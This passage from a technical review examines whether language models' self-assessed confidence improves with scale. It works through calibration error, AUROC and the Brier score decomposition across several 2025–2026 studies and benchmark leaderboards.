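Overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so it can fall because accuracy rises or because confidence drops. Suppose a model predicts that it will solve 80% of tasks and solves 40%. If its successor still predicts 80% but solves 50%, overconfidence falls from 0.40 to 0.30 with no change in confidence. Overconfidence would also fall to 0.30 if the successor still solved 40% but predicted 70%, and in that case the fall would come from lower confidence.

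Barkan and colleagues plot each model's predicted and true success rates, but they don't work out how much each rate contributed to the fall in Claude's overconfidence. Higher accuracy probably explains at least part of the fall. BigCodeBench is one of the four benchmarks in the capability score, so models with higher scores will tend to solve more of the tasks that the experiment uses to test their confidence. The apparent rise in AUROC is better evidence that Claude's self-assessment improved, because a gain in accuracy alone can leave AUROC unchanged, as it did for model A in the earlier example.

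The same reasoning makes the Llama and GPT results more informative. If the more capable models in these families solved more tasks, as the capability score suggests, but were just as overconfident, their stated confidence must have risen about as much as their accuracy.

Both numbers are available in a study of medical images. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) used questions about medical scans to test eight models that read both images and text. They had each model answer every question 20 times and based its confidence on how closely the answers agreed. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE with an equal number of answers in each bin.

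| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2B | 0.562 | 0.860 | 0.298 | 0.305 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 0.605 | 0.943 | 0.338 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-VL, 32B | 0.651 | 0.954 | 0.304 | 0.303 |
| InternVL3, 2B | 0.554 | 0.774 | 0.220 | 0.231 |
| InternVL3, 8B | 0.618 | 0.811 | 0.192 | 0.202 |
| InternVL3, 38B | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.218 | 0.237 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 0.434 | 0.640 | 0.206 | 0.226 |
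| LLaVA-NeXT, 34B | 0.472 | 0.751 | 0.279 | 0.293 |

Between the smallest and largest Qwen models, accuracy and mean confidence both rose by about 9 percentage points, so overconfidence hardly changed. In the LLaVA family, accuracy rose by 4 points and confidence by 11, which made the larger model more overconfident. The middle InternVL model had the lowest calibration error in its family, but it was also the most accurate. The largest InternVL model was less accurate and had a higher calibration error.

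Byun and colleagues also compared each model with the next larger one in its family, separately on each of three splits of the questions by type. Calibration error fell in 8 of the 15 comparisons and rose in 7, with an average increase of 0.012. The 15 results come from only eight models, so they are not independent, but they show no sign of a general benefit from size.

The researchers achieved far more with a simple correction called Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve to labelled examples and uses it to convert a model's confidence into more accurate probabilities. For the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models, this reduced the average ECE of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042. AUROC stayed the same, as it did for model B in the earlier example.

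### Calibration error and capability

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, using text-only questions. It covers more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia, other factual questions and mathematics problems. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured a model's confidence as the share of its answers in the largest group, and marked the model right if that group's answer was correct. Developers often don't publish how they trained their models, so the researchers used accuracy as a substitute for scale.

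They first looked at base models, which have had no training as assistants. When these models answered without reasoning first, nearly all were well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

Many of the models with assistant training were overconfident, and an overconfident model's accuracy limits how large its calibration error can be. The most overconfident model possible gives the same answer every time, so its confidence is always 1 and its calibration error is 1 minus its accuracy. The error can therefore reach 0.8 at an accuracy of 0.2, but only 0.1 at an accuracy of 0.9. This means calibration error can fall as models become more accurate just because there is less room for overconfidence. Nakkiran and colleagues found little correlation between accuracy and calibration error beyond the effect of this limit.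 They also found little correlation among underconfident models, except that the error tended to fall as accuracy approached 100%, and they were unsure whether that pattern was robust.

Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation for good calibration in base models doesn't depend on size. Training penalizes a model for giving a low probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce the penalty by making its preferred answers slightly less probable, and they argue that ordinary training should find such an easy improvement. This works only if the model can anticipate, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer. In a test on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the models that could easily learn to predict their own spread of answers were also well calibrated.

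Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge that calibration on multiple-choice questions improved with scale in earlier work, including that of Kadavath and colleagues. They say their own result concerns a different kind of confidence. The result also covers only calibration, so larger models might still be better at ranking their answers.

### Confidence during long tasks

Short tasks give a model little chance to find out how it is doing. Barkan and colleagues expected a model's predictions of its own success to improve as it worked through a longer task. They tested this with five OpenAI models and five Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems to fix in existing software. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls (running a command, for example) per task, and was asked for a new estimate of its chance of success after each call. The models were also told that accurate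 estimates mattered more than solving the task.

Most of the ten models did not improve as expected. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off ended with a significantly higher AUROC. GPT-4o was the weakest model in the experiment and the only one that became substantially less overconfident during it. Models that solved more tasks were typically no better at telling their successes from their failures.

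The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps because they quickly gained confidence on tasks they would solve. It then fell below its starting value as they slowly gained confidence on tasks they would fail. For several of the models, AUROC recovered when the researchers asked them to reflect on their finished work. So although Claude models had improved on short tasks, they still could not reliably judge their progress on long ones.

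#### Reviewing finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested three models then at the frontier on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average solution changes 107 lines across about four files. One copy of a model attempted each task, and separate copies of the same model estimated its chance of success. Copies assessing before the attempt could read the project's files but not run code. Those assessing afterwards could also read the proposed solution, and in some of these reviews the researchers told them to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

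| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean confidence, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC, before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, bug-finding review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before the attempt | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
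| ECE, bug-finding review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models were badly overconfident. Gemini succeeded on 22% of tasks but predicted 77% after reviewing its solutions, and its estimates before the attempt averaged 99%. Calibration was best with the bug-finding review, but the Brier scores from that review (0.31, 0.51 and 0.26) were still worse than the scores from predicting each model's overall success rate for every task (0.23, 0.17 and 0.20).

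For each model, AUROC was higher for estimates made before the attempt than for those made after an ordinary review, even though the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it might not know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a convincing solution, the reviewer estimated 82%, and the solution failed. However, the AUROC differences are small, and none is statistically significant, because with only 100 tasks the margins of error are roughly 0.12 to 0.15. Kaddour and colleagues' abstract on the ICLR website presents the advantage of early estimates without this caution.

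The bug-finding instructions also affected models differently. They lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence about as much on successful solutions (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12). This reduced overconfidence without making the model better at spotting failures, and Platt scaling of its ordinary reviews gave a lower ECE (0.01 compared with 0.30). Confidence fell more on failures than on successes for Claude (0.16 against 0.08) and Gemini (0.18 against 0.05), which suggests that these models found some real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant.

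Estimates made during the work show even more clearly that calibration can improve without better discrimination. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% to 17% and its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Both models' confidence fell for successes and failures alike. Because it had started far too high, the drop brought their estimates closer to the true success rate.

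Similar overconfidence appears outside programming. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.1 on five benchmarks, one of which simulates online shopping. The model was overconfident on every benchmark with three methods of obtaining confidence, and its ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66.

High overconfidence in recent models does not by itself show that self-assessment has failed to improve. Older models might have done worse on the same tasks. Researchers also choose difficult benchmarks for strong models, which lowers success rates and leaves more room for overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues saw no clear pattern across their three models, but they note that the models differ in more than scale and describe the effect of scale on overconfidence as unexplored.

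### Reasoning and later training

Developers have made many recent models more capable by training them to reason at length before they answer. In Barkan and colleagues' software-repair experiment, the reasoning models did no better than the others on overconfidence or AUROC, and sometimes did worse, although the researchers had expected them to notice their mistakes more often. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's AUROC rose significantly between the first step and the end of the tasks, but it did not at the medium reasoning setting, the only OpenAI entry whose AUROC failed to improve.

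Nakkiran and colleagues suggest why reasoning could harm calibration. Their theory requires a model to predict the spread of its own answers, but a model working through a difficult mathematics problem usually cannot predict its final answer until it has finished. Their base models were well calibrated on mathematics when they answered at once but became underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest lead over the others, so the model's confidence was well below its accuracy. This gap partly reflects how the researchers measured confidence, since a vote among 50 answers can be more reliable than any single answer.

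The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describes experiments by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved the models' answers but worsened their discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had better discrimination than larger ones. The experiments used only digit-manipulation tasks, so the result may not apply more widely. There is also evidence on the other side, such as the comparison that credited DeepSeek-R1's good calibration to its reasoning training.

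Results on other kinds of later training are also mixed. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example answers were reasonably well calibrated, but a version trained further on people's preferences was significantly worse. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were better calibrated after later training than before it. The two studies used different models and measured confidence differently, so they do not directly contradict each other. Together they show that a developer's training methods can change calibration considerably while size stays the same, which makes comparisons between successive commercial models hard to interpret.

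### How the first position can reply

Barkan and colleagues tested only a handful of models in each family, so they could easily have missed a real but modest effect of scale. Successive models also differ in training as well as capability. Tao and colleagues ran a better test of size by comparing Qwen3 models, and they found gains in both ECE and AUROC. The Claude trend is also evidence of improvement with scale, since it comes from the same experiment as the flat results for Llama and GPT.

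The lack of reasoning in the first experiment is a fair objection to its results on short tasks. The objection is weaker for the software-repair experiment, where four of the ten entries could use reasoning and showed no visible benefit from it.

Barkan and colleagues studied only programming, as did Kaddour and colleagues. Success in programming often depends on details that are hard to foresee, such as how a hidden test interprets an ambiguous instruction. A stronger model may fail mainly on such tasks, so its AUROC could stay flat even if it had become better at judging ordinary difficulty. The medical and semantic studies cover other domains, but they compare models by calibration error. The evidence that discrimination has not improved therefore comes almost entirely from programming.

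Those two studies also based confidence on agreement between repeated answers. This kind of measure did not improve with model size in Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues' work or on Kadavath and colleagues' programming tasks, and it may be a poor way to detect how well larger models can judge their own reliability. That would not explain the results of Barkan and colleagues, who used stated confidence, the method for which Tao and colleagues reported some of the clearest gains.

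The two sides may also disagree because they tested models of different sizes. Kadavath and colleagues and Tao and colleagues both included models below a billion parameters, and in the Qwen3 range the gains levelled off towards 32 billion. Barkan and colleagues tested commercial GPT and Claude models, most of which are probably well past that size. Self-assessment could therefore improve quickly among small models and slowly or not at all among the most capable ones. The medical results fit this explanation less well, because calibration error hardly changed between 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, a range in which the Qwen3 text models were still improving. Liu and colleagues find that existing work generally links larger size with better self-assessment, but that most of it covers either models below 9 billion parameters or commercial models of unknown size. The range in between, where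 any levelling-off would have to begin, has been studied much less.

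## How rising accuracy lowers calibration error

Much of the evidence that larger models assess themselves better is that their expected calibration error (ECE) is lower. This does not by itself show better self-assessment, because rising accuracy alone can lower ECE, as it did for model A in the earlier example. Whether it does so in real models depends on how much their confidence changes as they become more accurate.

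### A lower limit on ECE

If the gaps in ECE's bins kept their signs, their weighted average would be the model's overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy. ECE drops the signs, which can only make the result larger:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ| ≥ |Σₘ (nₘ/N) × (confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ)| = |mean confidence − accuracy|

The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. That is always true of a model that states the same confidence, c, for every answer, because it fills only one bin:

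ECE = |c − accuracy|

Suppose a model always says 0.9.

| Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.5 | overconfident |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | overconfident |
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | overconfident |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | underconfident |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.5 | underconfident |

If a model reports a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, each extra percentage point of accuracy lowers its ECE by one point until accuracy reaches 90%. After that, ECE rises again, although the model makes fewer mistakes. If every model did this, calibration would appear to improve with capability in a study of models between 40% and 90% accuracy, and to get worse in a study of models between 90% and 99%. AUROC would stay at 0.5 throughout, because right and wrong answers would all have the same confidence.

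A model that always states its own overall accuracy as its confidence has an ECE of zero, whatever that accuracy is, and an AUROC of 0.5. The same would be true of the baseline if it always stated 0.5. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes two extreme cases that separate calibration from correctness. A model that always states 0% confidence has no calibration error if it is always wrong, and the largest possible calibration error if it is always right.

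A model that could predict its overall accuracy on a test before seeing the results would have useful information about its own limits. It might, for example, give a confidence of 0.4 for every answer on a hard test and 0.9 for every answer on an easy one. But ECE on a single test cannot distinguish this ability from a habitual confidence level that happens to match the model's accuracy, or from a correction that a researcher fitted to past results.

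Rising accuracy lowers ECE only if confidence doesn't rise as much. In the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested, confidence evidently did rise as much, since the models were well calibrated regardless of their accuracy. But the study measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed, and stated confidence behaves quite differently.

### Eleven models with nearly fixed confidence

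The most direct evidence comes from *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, an August 2026 paper by Jianru Shen of the University of Montana. Shen tested eleven open models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Google's Gemma 3 families. The models answered questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. They gave a letter and a whole-number confidence for each question, making 25,168 predictions in all. Shen used 200 questions from each set to fit corrections and the remaining 1,271 ARC-Challenge and 617 TruthfulQA questions for testing.

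In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option always came first, so a model that tended to choose A would have looked accurate and, if confident, well calibrated. Shen shuffled the options before testing, after which always choosing A was correct only 24.8% of the time.

The table gives the results for the Qwen2.5 family and for the largest Gemma model, before any correction of their confidence.

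| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | ARC AUROC | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA ECE | TruthfulQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 0.337 | 0.497 | 0.522 | 0.224 | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.665 | 0.210 | 0.492 | 0.429 | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.750 | 0.229 | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.879 | 0.043 | 0.579 | 0.692 | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.918 | 0.023 | 0.655 | 0.785 | 0.129 | 0.629 |
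| Gemma 3, 12B | 0.892 | 0.068 | 0.509 | 0.671 | 0.262 | 0.640 |

Judged by ECE alone, the Qwen family's self-assessment improved greatly with scale, with ECE falling from 0.497 to 0.023 on ARC. Shen attributes the fall to accuracy rising to match the models' stated confidence, which hardly changed. Median confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests.

Published accuracy and ECE figures give a rough estimate of a model's mean confidence. ECE is at least mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy plus ECE is the highest mean confidence the model can have had. The sum equals its actual mean confidence if it was overconfident in every bin. For the five Qwen models on ARC, from smallest to largest, the sums are 0.83, 0.88, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.94. Accuracy rose by 58 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, while the sum rose by only 11, so the larger models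 were probably a little more confident than the smallest. For the three Gemma models, the sum stays between 0.91 and 0.96 on both tests, while accuracy ranges from 24% to 89%.

The same check explains the one case where a larger model had a higher ECE. Between 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, Qwen's accuracy on ARC rose by 8.5 points, but its ECE also rose slightly, from 0.210 to 0.229. The sum of accuracy and ECE rose by about ten points, so confidence seems to have risen by more than accuracy.

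Shen's attempts to correct the models' confidence provide a test of the lower limit. Temperature scaling pulls every confidence towards 0.5 but cannot move any past it. If a model is always more than 50% confident and right less than half the time, its ECE after temperature scaling must stay above 0.5 minus its accuracy. This limited the correction in eight of the 22 combinations of model and test. For the smallest Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the limit was 0.276, and the best temperature Shen found gave an ECE of 0.283.

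Platt scaling can also lower all of a model's confidence values, and it reduced the ECE of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on ARC from 0.687 to 0.030. That model answered 25.5% of the questions correctly, about the same as guessing, and its AUROC was 0.516. After the correction, it was close to a model that always states its own accuracy as its confidence, with a very low ECE but almost no ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Another correction, isotonic regression, replaces a model's confidence values with a rising series of steps fitted to past results. In the worst cases it left a single step, so the corrected model gave every answer the same confidence.

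#### What this leaves to the optimist

In the Qwen family, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.655 on ARC and from 0.477 to 0.629 on TruthfulQA. With this many questions, the margins of error are roughly 0.05 at most, so chance probably doesn't explain either rise. The smallest Qwen models' self-assessments were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the largest models' were somewhat better.

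The gain is modest and does not clearly appear in other model families. AUROC in the Llama family stayed between 0.468 and 0.538 on both tests. The largest Gemma model reached 0.640 on TruthfulQA but only 0.509 on ARC, where it was right 89.2% of the time. A user who checked its least confident answers on ARC would find hardly more errors than by checking answers at random, even though its ECE of 0.068 there would count as good self-assessment in most comparisons.

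Shen's results cover only multiple-choice questions and models of up to 14 billion parameters, all compressed to run on a laptop. When Shen reworded the request for confidence and retested three of the models on TruthfulQA, their median confidence was still between 0.90 and 0.95, although their accuracy ranged from 27% to 78%. The fixed confidence therefore doesn't depend on one particular wording, at least for those three models.

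### The hard–easy effect

Psychologists call a similar pattern in people the hard–easy effect. People are overconfident on hard questions and less so, or even underconfident, on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to a 1977 paper by Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More About How Much They Know?* The 2026 paper's simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through a person's imperfect sense of how hard a question is. Confidence therefore changes less than accuracy as difficulty changes, and the two match at some intermediate difficulty.

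The effect matters for comparisons between models because the same test is easier for a stronger model. Replacing a weak model with a strong one affects overconfidence in much the same way as giving one model an easier test. In both cases, overconfidence can change without any change in how well confidence follows difficulty.

To study the effect in language models, Michael and colleagues needed questions whose difficulty they could vary without changing the subject. Their test, LifeEval, gives a model an American's sex and current age and asks how old the person will be at death. The model also states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculate the real probability from official life tables, so they don't have to wait for individual outcomes or average over many of them.

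With a margin of one year, the eleven models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points but confidence rose by only 46. If the relation between them is roughly linear, the average model would be neither over- nor underconfident on questions it gets right about two-thirds of the time, but only because of how difficult those questions are.

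#### When accuracy is nearly the same

LifeEval also provides evidence that some models really are better calibrated. Even a perfect guesser would be right only 56.8% of the time, because nobody can know exactly when a person will die. Most models came close to that ceiling, so their accuracy differs too little to explain the differences in ECE. The last column shows how much overconfidence rises as questions go from certain to impossible. A value of 1 means confidence hardly responds to difficulty, and 0 means it follows difficulty closely.

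| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | Hard–easy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.484 | 0.599 | 0.142 | 0.941 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.535 | 0.720 | 0.185 | 0.874 |
| GPT-4o | 0.545 | 0.598 | 0.085 | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.545 | 0.531 | 0.040 | 0.180 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.542 | 0.541 | 0.029 | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.544 | 0.572 | 0.031 | 0.053 |

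The last three are reasoning models. Across all five reasoning models in the study, the correlation between stated confidence and true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other six models. Some of the reasoning models seem to have memorised the life tables, which gave them an unfair advantage. Michael and colleagues found strong signs of this in about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's responses and half of o3's, but in only one response from Claude Sonnet 3.7, which still had an ECE of 0.040. Memorisation cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 3.7's confidence followed difficulty far better than Claude Haiku 3's did.

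Size is a less likely cause than reasoning. The two Llama 3.1 models are the only pair that differ mainly in size. The larger one was 5 points more accurate but 12 points more confident, so its ECE was higher.

The same study includes a test in which accuracy cannot vary. The researchers showed each model questions with ready-made answers, about half of them fabricated, told it that the answers were its own, and asked how likely each was to be correct. For every model, 52.12% of the answers were true, but ECE ranged from 0.02 for o3 to 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the answers an average confidence of 96%. Its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.08, and accuracy cannot explain the difference.

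Even here, ECE is a poor measure of whether a model can spot a fabrication. Each model's ECE was within about 0.03 of the lowest value possible for its mean confidence, which is the gap between that confidence and 0.52. A model that gave every answer a 52% chance would have had an ECE of almost zero.

Easy tests produce the opposite error, underconfidence. On reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam, o3 was right 97.7% of the time but only 75.6% confident on average, and its ECE was 0.22. The 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 83.8% of the time with an average confidence of 85.5%, and its ECE was 0.12. Ranking the models by ECE would put Llama well ahead, mostly because o3 was underconfident on such an easy test.

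### Humanity's Last Exam from 2025 to 2026

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 specialist questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in January 2025, is one of the few tests of leading models with a published calibration figure for each model. In the paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), models were asked to state a confidence between 0% and 100% with each answer, and all of them had low accuracy and high calibration error. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, every reported score was still below 30% in September 2025, and most calibration errors were above 70%.

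The published error is a root-mean-square version of ECE, which Scale Labs also uses for its leaderboard. It squares the gap in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. With the same bins, it is always at least as large as ECE, so it is also at least as large as the difference between overall mean confidence and accuracy. A model's mean confidence therefore still can't exceed its accuracy plus its calibration error.

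The table combines Scale AI's May 2026 figures, taken from a copy of Wikipedia's article on the test, with figures for three models from an earlier copy dated February 2026. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4.4 | 80 | 84 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 4.5 | 77 | 82 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (February) | 5.7 | 83 | 89 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |
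| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GPT-5 Pro (February) | 31.6 | 49 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 34.4 | 46 | 80 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |

Calibration error has fallen by roughly as much as accuracy has risen. The four least accurate models, all from 2025 or earlier, averaged about 6% accuracy and a calibration error of 80. The four most accurate averaged 42% accuracy and a calibration error of 47. Accuracy rose by 36 points and calibration error fell by 33, as one would expect if the models' stated confidence had stayed about the same. From GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, accuracy rose by 13 points and calibration error fell by 11.

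Among the strongest models, however, higher accuracy does not always come with lower calibration error. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy in the table but a higher calibration error than GPT-5.4 Pro, Muse Spark or either version of Claude Opus. It was two points more accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro, but its calibration error was 13 points higher, so the two models must differ in how they state their confidence.

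The way the test's makers chose the questions also exaggerates the improvement over time. They kept questions that leading models of the day had failed or had answered no better than by guessing. This lowered those models' accuracy without changing their confidence, so they looked worse calibrated than they would have on questions chosen without regard to their mistakes. The makers did not filter the questions against later models in this way.

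#### Correcting the answers instead of the models

A team at Alibaba unintentionally ran something close to an experiment on this mechanism. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts check all 2,500 questions. They confirmed 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 that had faults in the question, answer or worked solution, and left 689 as uncertain. Then they tested the same models on the original and corrected versions.

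On the items where a question or answer had changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy rose from 7.9% to 47.5%, and its calibration error fell from 70 to 28. Averaged over the seven models with full results, accuracy rose by 34.4 points and calibration error fell by 34.3. On the whole test, where most items stayed the same, accuracy rose by an average of 9.0 points and calibration error fell by 8.9.

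Nobody had retrained the models or changed how they expressed confidence. Zhai and colleagues describe the lower error as a more faithful estimate of how confidence relates to correctness. They are right about this test, because the faulty answer key had marked many confident, correct answers as wrong. But the result also shows how strongly accuracy can determine calibration error. Correcting the test lowered calibration error by 34 points, more than the whole difference between the older and newer models on the leaderboard.

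Accuracy does not explain some of the differences in calibration error in the corrected figures. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, accuracy on the whole corrected test rose 8 points, from 38.8% to 46.8%, and calibration error fell 14 points, from 46 to 32. Gemini 3 Pro was slightly more accurate than Opus 4.6, at 48.2%, but had a calibration error of 49. Overconfidence therefore appears to have fallen between the two Claude models by more than the gain in accuracy alone would predict. These results do not include AUROC, so we cannot tell whether Opus 4.6 is also better than Opus 4.5 at identifying its own mistakes.

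### Bins and small samples

ECE also depends on how researchers bin the answers. Merging two bins never raises ECE, and lowers it when overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in the other. With a single bin, ECE reaches its lower limit, the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Models that state confidence between 0.8 and 1.0 for nearly every answer fill only two or three of the usual ten bins, so their ECE is often close to this limit. Michael and colleagues added a separate eleventh bin for answers given exactly 100% confidence.

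More bins bring a different error. Even a perfectly calibrated model will not be right on exactly 70% of the answers it gives 70% confidence, and ECE counts every chance deviation as a fault. For a bin of n answers with a true accuracy of p, the expected gap from chance alone is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If 200 answers are split equally into ten bins, each bin has 20. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the expected gap between confidence and accuracy is then about 0.09 in a bin where half the answers are right, and about 0.05 where 90% are right. With 2,000 answers, these figures fall to about 0.03 and 0.02. Because this bias shrinks as accuracy rises from 50% towards 100%, a more accurate model can have a slightly lower ECE even when both models are perfectly calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues replaced fixed bins with a version of ECE that smooths over neighbouring confidence values,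 but no method removes the uncertainty of having few answers.

None of this could produce a fall in ECE as large as the Qwen family's, from 0.497 to 0.023, but it matters more when comparing models that already have a low ECE. Platt scaling, fitted on 200 questions, raised the ECE of Shen's 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC from 0.023 to 0.033, although Shen writes that it improved calibration in every case. A change of 0.01 is too small to show whether the scaling did any harm.

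## What the Brier score combines

A model can have an ECE of zero with no discrimination, or a high AUROC while being far too confident. A single number covering both calibration and discrimination would make methods easier to compare, since those that do best on one measure often do worse on the other. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested more than ten ways of estimating confidence on six reasoning models, and the best AUROC (0.672) and the best ECE (0.148) came from different methods.

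The Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and verdict, is the usual choice for that single number. Kadavath and colleagues reported it because they had seen such trade-offs in their own results. Besides calibration and discrimination, the score includes a third component that depends only on accuracy and is often the largest.

### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that the Brier score splits exactly into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short proof. For a model that uses a limited set of confidence values:

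Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (accuracyₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Here nₖ is the number of answers with the k-th confidence value, accuracyₖ is the share of those answers that are right, and a is the model's overall accuracy.

Reliability measures calibration, much as ECE does, but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and a perfectly calibrated model has a reliability of zero. Resolution measures how far the share of right answers in each confidence group lies from the overall accuracy. It is zero if every group has the same share, so that answers given 90% confidence are right only as often as answers given 60%. Higher resolution is better, so the formula subtracts it. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy, not on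 its confidence, and equals the Brier score of a model that gives that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

The baseline model's confidence in the first section differs from its accuracy by 0.3 in one half of its answers and by 0.2 in the other, so its reliability is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.065. The two halves are right 60% and 40% of the time, each 0.1 away from the overall accuracy of 0.5, which gives a resolution of 0.010. Uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

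| | Baseline | A: accuracy only | B: calibration only | C: discrimination only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.160 |
| Uncertainty | 0.250 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.305 | 0.164 | 0.240 | 0.215 |

The Brier score falls by 0.141, or nearly half, from the baseline to model A. Lower uncertainty accounts for 0.090 of the fall and better reliability for 0.057, while the drop in resolution adds back 0.006. The whole improvement comes from 30 more right answers, because reliability improved only as accuracy moved closer to the confidence values the model was already using.

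Resolution fell even though model A has the same AUROC as the baseline. When most answers are right, the share of right answers in any group has less room to differ from the overall share. Resolution, too, therefore depends on accuracy as well as discrimination.

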